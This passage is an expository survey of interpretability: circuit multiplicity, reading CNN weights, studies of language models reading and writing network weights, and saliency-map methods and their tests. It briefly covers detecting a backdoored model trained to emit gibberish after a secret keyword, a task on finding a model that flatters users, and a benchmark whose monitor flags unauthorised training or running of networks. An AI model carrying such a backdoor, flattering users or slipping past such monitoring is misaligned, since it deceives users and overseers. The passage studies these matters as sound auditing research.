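| Is channel 5 the wheel detector? | May differ | May differ |

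Anyone who can run the network can answer the question about the grey patch without access to the weights. Saliency maps score pixels by their importance, and some methods for making them are designed to give the same map for any two networks that compute the same function. Such a map cannot show whether a particular network has a wheel detector. To find out, a researcher has to examine that network's activations or weights.

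The effect of further training can also depend on a network's internal steps. The two skull networks give almost the same outputs, but small changes to their weights affect them very differently, so one might learn a new picture better than the other.

### Whether several descriptions can be correct

More than one explanation of a network can be valid. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption that every network has "One True Decomposition" into parts. Biologists, for example, can correctly describe a nerve cell as firing or explain the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a description of a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

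This reply works well when the descriptions differ in their level of detail. For example, "the unit counts the inputs" and "the unit is high when neither input is on" can both be true. The reply is less convincing against Méloux and colleagues' strongest cases, because they held the purpose and the type of description fixed. They also consider the pragmatic answer that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the available ones let people predict and control the network.

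A more demanding test is whether two descriptions predict different results from the same intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two units, A and B, copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A or only B reproduces every output. Both circuits are as small as possible, so we can't choose between them by simplicity. But if the input is 1 and a researcher forces A to 0, the A-only circuit predicts an output of 0, while the real network still returns 1 because of B. Each unit is sufficient to produce the output, so the network does not rely on A alone.

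Studies of language models give mixed evidence. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models that had to continue a repeated sequence. The circuits differed in their connections depending on how common the words were, but connections found with one group of words also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Here the different circuits appear to be partial views of one mechanism.

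Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found much less agreement about how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "John gave the drink to" with the right name. Mahale varied settings that published methods leave to the researcher, such as how to disable a connection and how to score the result. Of the 7,561 analyses that produced a circuit, 47.9 percent located the behaviour mainly in early layers and 43.6 percent in late ones. Some of this disagreement came from comparing circuits of very different sizes, but among circuits of equal size, 27 percent of pairs still differed in location. The circuits also behaved differently, so they cannot all be interchangeable descriptions of one mechanism.

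Both studies concern transformers, and each covers only one or two tasks. In image classifiers, too, the circuit a method finds can change with the example pictures, as *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) discusses. A researcher who reports a wheel detector in a CNN can allow for other correct descriptions of the same channel, but should still predict what happens to the scores when someone switches that channel off.

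## Reading a network from its weights alone

Anyone with a network's weights file can read every number in it. The weights in the first layer multiply the red, green and blue values of pixels, so a reader knows what each weight applies to. The weights in later layers multiply the results of earlier layers, and a reader who doesn't know what those results represent can't tell what the weights are for.

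### Viewing filters as colour patches

A program can display a first-layer filter of the running example as a nine-pixel image by using its three grids as the red, green and blue channels. In each channel, medium brightness stands for a weight of zero, higher brightness for positive weights and lower brightness for negative ones. If all three grids are copies of the edge filter, the image has a black column on the left, a grey one in the middle and a white one on the right. If the red grid contains only 1s, the green only 0s and the blue only −1s, the image is orange.

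An image of a filter's weights resembles what the filter detects because, among all patches with the same sum of squared values, the filter responds most to the one whose values are proportional to its weights. In the running example, the program first shifts each colour in the picture to an average of zero, so negative values mean darker than average. A patch with red at 1, green at 0 and blue at −1 gives the orange filter a total of 18, while a white patch, with all three colours at 1, gives 0.

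Some of these images are mostly noise, because training starts from random weights and may not change them much. In a CNN that Ahmed trained on 2,400 photographs of fast food, 95.8 percent of the first-layer weights were still within the range PyTorch uses for starting values.

A second-layer filter has 16 grids, one for each channel it receives, and none of those channels is red, green or blue. A weight of 0.5 in the fifth grid adds half the response of channel 5, whatever channel 5 detects. It might seem that a reader could multiply the two layers together to get a larger colour patch, but the ReLU prevents this. Suppose one channel uses the edge filter, another uses the same filter with opposite signs, and a second-layer unit adds the two. Leaving pooling and batch normalisation aside, if the edge filter's sum is e, the unit computes

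ReLU(e) + ReLU(−e),

which is 3 for a dark-to-bright edge and also 3 for a bright-to-dark one. Adding the two filters weight by weight gives nine zeros. The combined patch would be plain grey, although the unit responds to every vertical edge.

The output layer is also partly readable, because each output stands for a category. If a dense unit has positive weights to the cat, dog and horse outputs and negative weights to truck and ship, it helps separate animals from vehicles. A reader who has the list of categories can see this without knowing what activates the unit. The first and last layers of the running example together hold 1,458 weights, or about 1 percent of the total.

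### Naming a game from the first layer

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2 November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, could work out what small networks do from their raw weights, and could also write working networks and repair faulty ones without gradient descent. The researchers call this *weight-space programming*.

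Astra had much more help in some tests than in others. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) sorted the tests by what the model was given, and *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) examined how many trials each result was based on. The table draws on both. "PPO" is a standard method of training by trial and error.

| Task | Weights in the network | Help | Result |
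|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | Labelled input channels | 4 of 4 correct |
| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | No tools | 3 of 3 correct |
| Repair a controller for a simulated car | 172,000 | Recording of one failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Write networks for three arcade games | 20,000 | The games' source code | Beat networks that PPO trained for 100 million steps |
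| Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Python, up to 50 runs of the network | With 50 runs, won 70–79% of games against a trained network of the same size |
| Name the language of a text model | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 correct |
| Find the model that flatters its users | 270 million | Python | Failed, then 3 of 3 after seeing some internal activations |
| Improve a language model's mathematics | 800 million | Python, 50 rounds of practice problems | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

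Astra worked without tools only on networks with at most 172,000 weights. On the last task in the table, its strongest attempt took 80 Python runs over 20.3 hours (Franzen, 2026, *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*). The model under repair, Qwen3.5-0.8B, tended to repeat itself until it reached its length limit. Astra traced the repetition to one pattern of activations in two layers and removed that pattern from 0.016 percent of the weights. The share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93 to 33 percent, so the edit mostly let the model finish calculations it could already do. With half as many rounds of practice problems, the score reached only 14.1 percent, and Maier notes that Astra made only one attempt at each budget.

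The game test is closer to pure reading, but the prompt contained a strong hint. Each network received a 10×10 grid with five channels, which the prompt labelled as the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of Python to measure how strongly the first layer weighted each cell, and plotted the results. The Breakout plot shows the agent's cells in a row along the bottom, where the paddle moves, and the Pac-Man plot shows the maze.

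A group at the Alan Turing Institute explains that these maps arise because the weights on an input that is always zero in training have a gradient of zero, so they keep their small starting values. Each channel's map therefore roughly records where that kind of object appeared. This depends on the first layer having a separate weight for every cell. A convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere, so its weights would contain no such map.

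The same group repeated the test in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026). Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts, and both fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so they were using the weights' values. A single success can still mislead. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, found that the much smaller Qwen model named three of the games, but Goworek and colleagues found that it was right in only 38 percent of 132 attempts.

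Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games of their own. One was a version of Whac-A-Mole, in which moles appear in nine holes and the player hits them by choosing the action "do nothing". Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but it described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In a game where an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it, Astra described the layout almost perfectly but never identified the shooting, and it called the game Frogger. It identified where things were on the board more reliably than what happened to them.

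### Claude's reading of small image classifiers

Ahmed's audit tested whether a language model could read convolutional networks, which come without a map. Each prompt gave Claude Opus 5.5 the layer formulas and every weight, rounded to three decimal places, as plain text. Rounding changed the networks' accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points. The prompt labelled the inputs red, green and blue but did not name the categories. Every question went to a fresh session without tools, so Claude could not run the network or use a calculator.

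Ahmed trained the networks on five image datasets: CIFAR-10, cursive Japanese characters (KMNIST), cats and dogs, fast food, and satellite pictures of six kinds of land (SAT-6). The networks in the table have the same architecture as the running example, adjusted for the number of categories, except for the satellite classifier, which has 13, 33 and 77 filters.

| Network | Test accuracy | Claude's answer | Stated confidence |
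|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.36% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, outputs reordered | 82.37% | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, weights shuffled | 7.78% | CIFAR-10, as a best guess | 45% |
| Japanese characters | 97.84% | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 80% |
| Cats and dogs | 87.70% | Real and AI-generated pictures (CIFAKE) | 30% |
| Fast food | 54.67% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Satellite pictures | 99.57% | CIFAR-10 animals | 70% |

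For the unmodified CIFAR-10 network, Claude pointed to a real pattern in the output layer. CIFAR-10 normally puts vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at outputs 2 to 7. Seven of the dense units have weights of one sign for all the vehicles and the opposite sign for all the animals, and no other sign pattern occurs in more than three units. With a revised prompt that did not ask for a dataset's name, Claude described all ten categories correctly and in the right positions.

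To find out whether those names came from the weights, Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network still computed the same ten scores but listed them in a different order. Claude found the split at the new positions, which it could not have known from memory. It then concluded that the outputs followed the standard order. It interpreted nine pairs of outputs and got all nine wrong, for instance reading automobile and truck as deer and horse. One mistaken assumption about the order would produce all nine errors, so they are not independent. They still show that Claude took the names from the standard order, because a reader who had traced the vehicle features back to the image could have recognised them at any position.

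Claude's local calculations were often impressive. In one case, the prompt described the grey KMNIST images as colour images, but Claude worked out from the weights that they probably had no colour. Each first-layer filter has 27 weights, in three grids of nine, one grid for each colour channel. PyTorch draws each weight at random between −1/√27 and 1/√27, or about ±0.192, so two weights can start at most 0.385 apart. If the three channels are identical, matching weights in the three grids have the same gradients, so training moves them by the same amount and the gaps between them never change. A gap above 0.385 would have shown that the images were in colour, but the largest gap in this network was 0.367.

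The reverse inference is less reliable. The fast-food network learned from colour photographs, but its largest gap was only 0.383 because training had changed its weights so little. Claude's further inference, from grey strokes to MNIST, was a guess, although the way Ahmed scaled the images had made their background look more like MNIST's than it should have.

Claude could also estimate how long a network had trained. PyTorch starts batch normalisation's stored variance at 1. At each update, it keeps nine tenths of the old value and adds a tenth of the current batch's variance. In a channel that hardly varies, the stored value falls to about 0.9 after one update, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three. Claude found values near 0.729 in a satellite classifier and correctly inferred that it had gone through about three updates.

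Claude made its most serious error on the fully trained satellite classifier. It found a channel that favoured output 4, described it as "dark green", and concluded that output 4 was "frog". The channel does respond to green and affects output 4 most strongly, but output 4 is trees. Claude also noticed that outputs 1 and 3 were closely related and called them "cat" and "dog", when they are buildings and roads. It labelled another channel "blue" and used it to identify an output as "bird", but that channel responds less to bluer pictures.

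Few of these failures came from misreading numbers. Ahmed's tallies cover 164 quoted values or groups of values, and only two did not match the weights file. The trouble came from interpreting a small sample of the values. In one network for cats and dogs, Claude looked at 10 of the 78 dense units and found that evidence for the categories decreased from the top row of the image to the bottom, which it took as a sign of heads and ears. Across all 78 units, however, the evidence is strongest in the second row. In several sessions, Claude reported that it had not traced the middle layers in detail.

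The audit covers one language model, and most of the set-ups ran only once. The task was also very demanding, since nobody could work through 2.9 million multiplications by hand in one reply. Ahmed did not ask Claude to calculate the scores for a particular image, which would have tested directly whether it could trace the network. The reordered network was tested only with the original prompt, which encouraged Claude to name a well-known dataset. The results show that naming CIFAR-10 correctly is weak evidence of having understood a CIFAR-10 classifier, but they do not refute Takehi and colleagues, who used another model and other networks.

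### Reading with a calculator

Some of Claude's difficulties might disappear if it could do arithmetic by computer. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is a benchmark that allows this, with 42 tasks on networks of 2,000 to 7 billion weights. The models being tested can analyse the weights with NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, but monitoring software looks for attempts to train the network or run it without permission. The benchmark also reorders or rotates each network's internal channels without changing its function, so a model cannot rely on positions it remembers from a published network.

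Scores run from 0 to 1:

score = gain × e^(−2.23 × damage) × (1 − 0.1 × edit size) × (1 − 0.1 × computation used).

"Gain" is success at the task, and "damage" is the loss of performance on other tasks. Edit size and computation are fractions of the amounts allowed. A perfect repair that reduces the network's performance on other tasks by 10 percent can therefore score at most 0.8.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek v4-flash | GPT-6.1 Sol |
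|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 10 | 0.671 | 0.656 | 0.744 | 0.470 | 0.928 |
| Repairing networks | 13 | 0.300 | 0.381 | 0.404 | 0.187 | 0.571 (9 tasks) |
| Recognising impossible edits | 5 | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.181 | 0.260 |
| Writing networks | 6 | 0.369 | 0.569 | 0.829 | 0.000 | 0.863 |
| Compressing networks without data | 8 | 0.177 | 0.225 | 0.207 | 0.238 | 0.220 |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored an average of 0.535 across the five types on the full set of tasks. On the 38 tasks that all five models attempted, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.568 and Opus 0.546. These scores are lower bounds, because a run that triggers the monitoring software scores 0 until a person reviews it, and nobody had reviewed any of those runs yet.

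The gap between reading and repairing suggests that a model can identify what a network does without being able to change it safely. The Claude models scored about as well as random guessing on the impossible-edit tasks, in which a model must determine whether a network has a blocked skill or never learned it. Some low scores may occur because the weights alone don't provide enough information, since half of the benchmark's reference solutions used access that the models did not have, such as gradients on sample prompts.

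### Weights written as programs

Networks that language models write are much easier to read. Astra's Breakout network has 20,486 weights, only 815 of them nonzero. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate the network into ordinary Python without running it. Each did so within about six minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The network ignores the bricks. Two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

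The weights in Astra's network look different from trained weights. The typical nonzero weight is 10 and the largest is 1,000. In a comparable network trained with PPO, nearly all the weights are nonzero, the typical size is 0.08 and the largest is below 9.

Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, found the same pattern in a larger experiment with 20 unpublished games. When the four strongest language models could design their own networks, 93 percent of the weights were exactly zero, and 90 percent of the rest were small integers or powers of two. The weights carry out logical steps much as a program does. For example, 1 − min(ReLU(x), 1) acts as a logical "not" because it is 1 when x is 0 and 0 when x is 1.

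The models also wrote weights for a fixed convolutional network, whose first layer has filters of the kind discussed above. The games use 16 colours, each with its own input channel. In the written networks, 73 percent of the first-layer channels that use colour either apply one grid of weights to at least eight colours or repeat one detector for at least four. In a trained version of the network, every first-layer channel has a different grid for each of the 16 colours. A reader can summarise such a written filter as "find this shape in any of these colours", but can't summarise a trained one that way.

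The difference affects how the networks behave. When Lehmann changed a game's appearance but kept its rules and levels, a network trained on those levels fell from 92 percent success to 13 percent, while Astra's written networks lost about one percentage point. The comparison is uneven, because the language models had read the games' source code and the trained networks had seen only a few levels. Written networks are also sensitive to small changes in their weights. Adding random noise one ten-thousandth of the weights' typical size cut the networks' success from 51 to 5 percent.

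People can also check what the writer says about a written network. For five of the convolutional networks, Lehmann predicted the effect of disabling the parts that the language model had named, and 14 of 17 predictions were correct. Disabling the channels that one model described as a "flood fill", which spreads a signal across connected cells, reduced success from 97 percent to zero.

The usual loss does not favour zeros or whole numbers, so it does not push gradient descent towards such tidy weights. Written weights also work best when someone can state the rules for the task. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a classifier for handwritten digits without seeing any images. On average, its networks recognised 49.6 percent of digits, compared with 82.0 percent for a program that compares each picture with the average image of each digit, and 96.7 percent for a trained network of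 the same design. This fits Lillicrap and Kording's argument that recognition is hard to reduce to compact rules, although the result shows only that Astra did not find such rules.

### What access to the weights provides

Two readers who had every weight of the Breakout network recovered a complete program, while a reader who had every weight of the satellite classifier mistook trees for frogs. Publishing the weights lets people run, copy and study a network, but how much a person or language model can learn by looking at them depends heavily on how they were produced.

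More capable readers may do better than Claude did. Ahmed cites Weight Oracles, a system that trains language models to read weights and uses code for part of the calculation. It can simulate small transformers with up to 99 percent accuracy, but a simulation, like a trace, does not explain what the middle layers detect.

The weights determine which pictures raise the score for output 4, but the category's name comes from the labels that people gave the training images, so even a perfect trace would not contain the word "tree". Anyone reading the weights therefore needs some knowledge of the world to name the category. Familiar examples are a reasonable first guess, but Claude's mistake was to settle on animals without evidence that could distinguish them from land seen from above.

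An auditor can sometimes tell from a network's weights that something is wrong before knowing what it is. Goworek and colleagues trained two small language models and taught one of them to produce gibberish after a secret keyword. When they mixed the bad examples in throughout training, Astra identified the altered model from the weights alone in 10 of 10 attempts. It found unusual weights for some rarely used symbols and wrongly identified those symbols as the trigger. It never found the keyword or described the behaviour.

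For the satellite classifier, Ahmed could correct "frog" to "trees" by comparing the channel's activations with real satellite pictures. The channel responded most strongly to pictures of trees, and its activations rose with the amount of green in the pictures. The test used the same weights Claude had read, but it also required the pictures and a computer to run the network.

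## Saliency maps: which pixels an output depends on

A saliency map is an image that scores each pixel or region by its importance for one output. Software usually displays it as bright patches over the photograph. Suppose the running example labels a photograph of a cat on a sofa "cat", and a researcher wants to know which part of the picture raised the "cat" score. If the brightest patch covers the sofa, the network may have learned to recognise furniture.

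"Importance" has no single definition, so different methods can produce different maps for the same network and picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, cites Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means both put the features in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

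### The gradient of a score

The simplest saliency map uses backpropagation, as training does, but keeps the weights fixed and finds how the score S responds to each input value:

importance of input i = ∂S/∂xᵢ.

The program runs the network on the picture, picks one output, such as "cat", and passes its gradient back through all the layers to the image. For the running example, this gives 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value. The program then combines the three numbers at each pixel into one, for instance by keeping the largest absolute value.

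If the network consisted of only the edge filter and a ReLU, the gradient for a patch with a bright right-hand column would be the filter itself, with −1, 0, 1 in each row. The black left-hand column would be as important as the bright one, because brightening it would lower the response as fast as brightening the right-hand column would raise it. For a patch with a negative total, the ReLU returns zero and all nine gradients are zero.

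A gradient describes only very small changes, which can make it misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x appears unimportant, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. Likewise, if a network already gives "cat" a probability close to 1, brightening the whiskers slightly may not change the score.

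Gradient maps of photographs also tend to look speckled. A method called SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the picture and averages their gradients. Sarpong and Commey explain that this average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the function. This is not true if the program takes absolute values before averaging.

### Integrated gradients

To deal with flat regions, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed *integrated gradients*, which compares the picture x with a baseline b that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image:

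attribution of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂S/∂xᵢ on the straight line from b to x.

The program blends the two images in, say, 50 proportions, from almost black to the full picture. It computes the gradient for each blend, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the picture and the baseline. In the example above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

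The attributions add up to S(x) − S(b), a property called *completeness*. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 blends usually bring the total within 5 percent of this difference, and they advise programmers to check the sum.

The choice of baseline can change which inputs receive attribution. Sarpong and Commey use the function f = x₁ × x₂ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each input receives 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first receives 0 and the second receives 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Both results are correct, but each explains the change in output from a different baseline. With a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − bᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so the fur of a perfectly black cat would get no attribution, however much the network relied on it.

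### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces a coarser map from the channels of a late convolutional layer. It gives each channel k a weight based on the gradient of the score with respect to that channel's activations Aₖ, then adds the channels together:

weight of channel k = average over all positions of ∂S/∂Aₖ

map = ReLU(sum over k of weight of channel k × Aₖ).

Suppose the layer has two channels of 2×2 activations. The first is [[1, 0], [0, 0]] with weight 2, and the second is [[0, 0], [0, 3]] with weight −1. Their weighted sum is [[2, 0], [0, −3]]. The ReLU replaces the −3 with zero, so the map is [[2, 0], [0, 0]]. A viewer can see that the top-left corner counted for the category, but not that the bottom-right corner counted more strongly against it.

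The program then enlarges the map to the size of the picture. In the running example, the last channels are 4×4, so each value covers a block of 8×8 pixels. But each activation depends on a patch of up to 22×22 pixels, so the pixels that made a block bright may lie outside it.

Averaging the gradients can also hide a channel. Suppose a channel's activations are [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and its gradients are [[4, −4], [0, 0]]. The gradients average to zero, so the channel disappears from the map, even though its one active position raises the score. This can happen in the running example because the dense layer gives every position its own weights. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which gives 4 in the top-left corner. The problem does not arise if a network averages each channel over all positions and passes the averages straight to the output layer, because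 the gradients within a channel are then all equal.

### Passing the score backwards

*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, treats the score as a quantity to divide among the pixels. Starting at the output, the program splits the relevance R of each unit j among the units i that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

Rᵢ = sum over j of (xᵢwᵢⱼ / total of all contributions to j) × Rⱼ.

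When the edge filter returns 3 for a bright right-hand column, each of the three bright pixels has contributed 1, so each receives a relevance of 1. The black pixels receive none, whereas the plain gradient gave the left-hand column −1. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 100 and −99 split a relevance of 1 into 100 and −99. Common versions of the rule add a small constant to the denominator or give extra weight to positive contributions.

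*DeepLIFT* also works backwards through the layers, but it compares every activation with its value for a baseline image. Under its Rescale rule, it replaces the gradient of each ReLU with the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input. If the input goes from −1 for the baseline to 1 for the picture, the output goes from 0 to 1, and the ratio is 1/2. DeepLIFT can therefore account for changes that cross a flat region in one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needs many.

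*Guided backpropagation* also changes the backward pass, discarding negative signals at each ReLU. Its maps can look clean, but they may leave out inputs that lower the score.

### Covering parts of the picture

Occlusion requires no gradients. The program replaces a patch of the picture, often with grey, and runs the network again:

importance of patch P = S(picture) − S(picture with P replaced).

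An 8×8 square that moves four pixels at a time has 49 positions in a 32×32 picture, so a map takes 50 runs of the network, including one on the original picture.

Occlusion can miss evidence that appears twice. If a network gives a high score whenever it detects at least one ear, covering just one ear doesn't change the score, so the map marks neither. *SHAP* avoids this by revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change each one causes. The method comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a joint payoff. The ear revealed first causes the whole increase, and each ear comes first in half of the orders, so each receives half the credit. An image has too many orders to try them all, so the software estimates the result by hiding groups of pixels.

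SHAP and integrated gradients both have the completeness property, but they can credit inputs differently. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₂ is larger all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. SHAP gives each input half, because neither can raise the output while the other stays at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

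### Maps for two networks with the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a map should depend only on the function a network computes. They call this requirement *implementation invariance*: if two networks give equal outputs for every input, their attributions must be identical. "Implementation" here refers to the layers and weights, not to the library that runs them. They illustrate the requirement with two small networks:

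- f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks subtract the 1 at different stages but compute the same function. If x₁ is at least 1, the stage makes no difference, and if x₁ is below 1, both return 0. Both return 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

For *integrated gradients*, the line from the baseline to the input consists of the points (3t, t) for t from 0 to 1. Along this line, both networks output ReLU(2t − 1), which is zero for the first half. In the second half, the gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The averages over the whole line are 0.5 and −0.5, and multiplying them by the distances 3 and 1 gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks.

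*DeepLIFT*'s attributions depend on where the subtraction happens. In f, the sum inside the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 and the output goes from 0 to 1, so the ratio of the output's change to the sum's change is 1/2. The inputs contribute 3 and −1 to the sum's change, and multiplying by the ratio gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5). In g, the inner ReLU turns the change of 3 in x₁ into a change of 2. The sum inside the outer ReLU and the output both go from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1 and the attributions are (2, −1).

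The LRP rule given above produces the same two answers as DeepLIFT. But if the rule also assigns a share of relevance to the constant −1, the inputs get (3, −1) in both networks, so whether LRP is invariant can depend on how the rule treats constants. Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and the standard LRP rules as invariant in one table but only conditionally invariant in another. The calculation for f and g shows that the Rescale rule is not invariant in general.

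Guided backpropagation fails more clearly in network f. For any x₁ above 1, raising x₂ from zero lowers the output, but the method always gives x₂ an attribution of zero because it discards the negative signal passed back to x₂.

The methods sort as follows.

| Method | Same map whenever the function is the same? | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes | One backward pass |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | One backward pass per noisy copy |
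| Integrated gradients | Yes | Usually 20 to 300 backward passes |
| Occlusion, SHAP | Yes | Many runs of the network |
| LRP | Depends on the rule | One backward pass |
| DeepLIFT | No | One backward pass |
| Guided backpropagation | No | One backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | No | One backward pass |

Grad-CAM gives the same map after an engineer reorders or rescales the channels. Doubling a channel's activations halves its gradients, so their product stays the same. But a network that computes the same scores in a different way may have different channels in its last layer, so its map can differ.

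The case for invariance is strongest when someone wants to know what would change a decision. If a network classifies a patient's scan as diseased, the patient can reasonably ask which part of the scan mattered, and it would be odd if the answer depended on where the network subtracts a 1. Sundararajan and colleagues add that training may produce either version by chance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) warns that attributions that lack invariance may carry information about the architecture.

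Someone studying the learned algorithm may want exactly that information. A map that depends only on the function could not show how differently the two skull networks are organised. But a map can depend on the inner form without explaining it. The DeepLIFT results for f and g differ, yet nobody could work out from (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1) where each network subtracts the 1. A method called *conductance* addresses the inner form more directly by applying integrated gradients to hidden units, which shows how much of the change in score passes through each one.

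### Randomising the weights

A saliency map can look convincing just because it outlines the object. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing a map by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output downwards, and making the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be explaining what the network has learned. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained one.

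Sarpong and Commey report that plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients passed both checks, while guided backpropagation failed both. Its maps looked much the same when the network's weights were random. A map that traces the edges in a photograph of a cat will often match the cat's outline, whether or not the network can recognise cats.

Sarpong and Commey later called the checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be useless for a practical task. A hypothetical program that scattered random dots, using the weights as the random seed, would pass because its map would change whenever the weights changed.

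They also stress that the result applies only to a particular implementation, architecture and dataset, not to a formula in general. The dataset matters, for example, when the images are handwritten digits on a black background. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, so every black pixel gets zero whatever the weights are. The map will show the shape of the digit both before and after the weights are randomised, and a person comparing the two maps by eye may conclude that the method failed, even if the values along the strokes have changed completely.

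### Deletion and insertion curves

Another kind of test checks whether the highlighted pixels affect the score. In a *deletion* test, the program removes pixels from most to least important and records the network's confidence after each step. In an *insertion* test, it starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both tests for images.

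The usual summary is the area under the curve. Suppose a program deletes a picture's pixels in the map's order, in four equal steps, and the confidence goes 1, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0, which gives an area of 0.2. If deletion in random order gives 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0, the area is 0.5. A good map should give a smaller area than random order for deletion and a larger one for insertion.

Two recent studies applied these tests to very similar CNNs and got opposite results for deletion. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) trained a network with about 290,000 weights to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) trained one with about 298,000 weights to recognise 38 hand signs. Each study tested Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, a variant that usually gives more compact maps, on 200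 test images with a blurred baseline.

| Order of pixels | Plants, deletion | Plants, insertion | Signs, deletion | Signs, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.225 | 0.902 | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| The two Grad-CAM methods | 0.340 and 0.356 | 0.925 and 0.932 | 0.081 and 0.110 | 0.774 and 0.888 |

For hand signs, deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order gave an area under the confidence curve well under half that of random deletion. For plants, deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order lowered confidence more slowly than random deletion did.

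Mandal and colleagues attribute the difference to the pictures. A hand takes up a small part of the frame, so removing it destroys the evidence. A leaf fills most of the frame and may show signs of disease all over, so the network can still recognise the disease when one region is removed.

Another possible explanation is that random deletion lowered the network's confidence because the network handles speckled images badly, not because the randomly chosen pixels were important. Deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order removes neighbouring ones together, while random deletion scatters the damage across the picture, much like noise. When Mandal and colleagues tested the plant network on poor images, its accuracy stayed above 90 percent for all but the strongest of five levels of blur. With noise, it fell to 67 percent at the third level and 20 percent at the fifth.

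Mandal and colleagues conclude that insertion is the more informative test for such pictures. They may be right, but they reached this view after seeing which test gave better results for their maps, and random order already scored 0.902 on insertion, leaving little room for improvement. Their evidence that the network relies on diseased tissue is weaker than the evidence that the sign-language network relies on the hand. They had also not yet compared their maps with experts' outlines of the disease.

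Both studies also ran the weight-randomisation check. In each, randomising the last stage and the classifier made the Grad-CAM map almost uniform. The two sets of maps had the same result on this check, although their deletion test results differed sharply.

The sign-language study also shows why maps shouldn't be judged by their sharpness. Grad-CAM++ marked the fingers more tightly than Grad-CAM, but when Ahmed and Syfullah masked the pictures with the maps, the network's confidence fell by an average of 97 percent with Grad-CAM++ and 54 percent with Grad-CAM. The network was using more of the hand than the Grad-CAM++ maps showed.

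### What to put in place of a deleted pixel

Deletion tests are hard to interpret because the program has to replace the deleted pixels with something. A black square on a photograph is itself a visible object, and the training images may not have included one. The network's confidence may fall because evidence was removed or because the new image is unlike those it was trained on.

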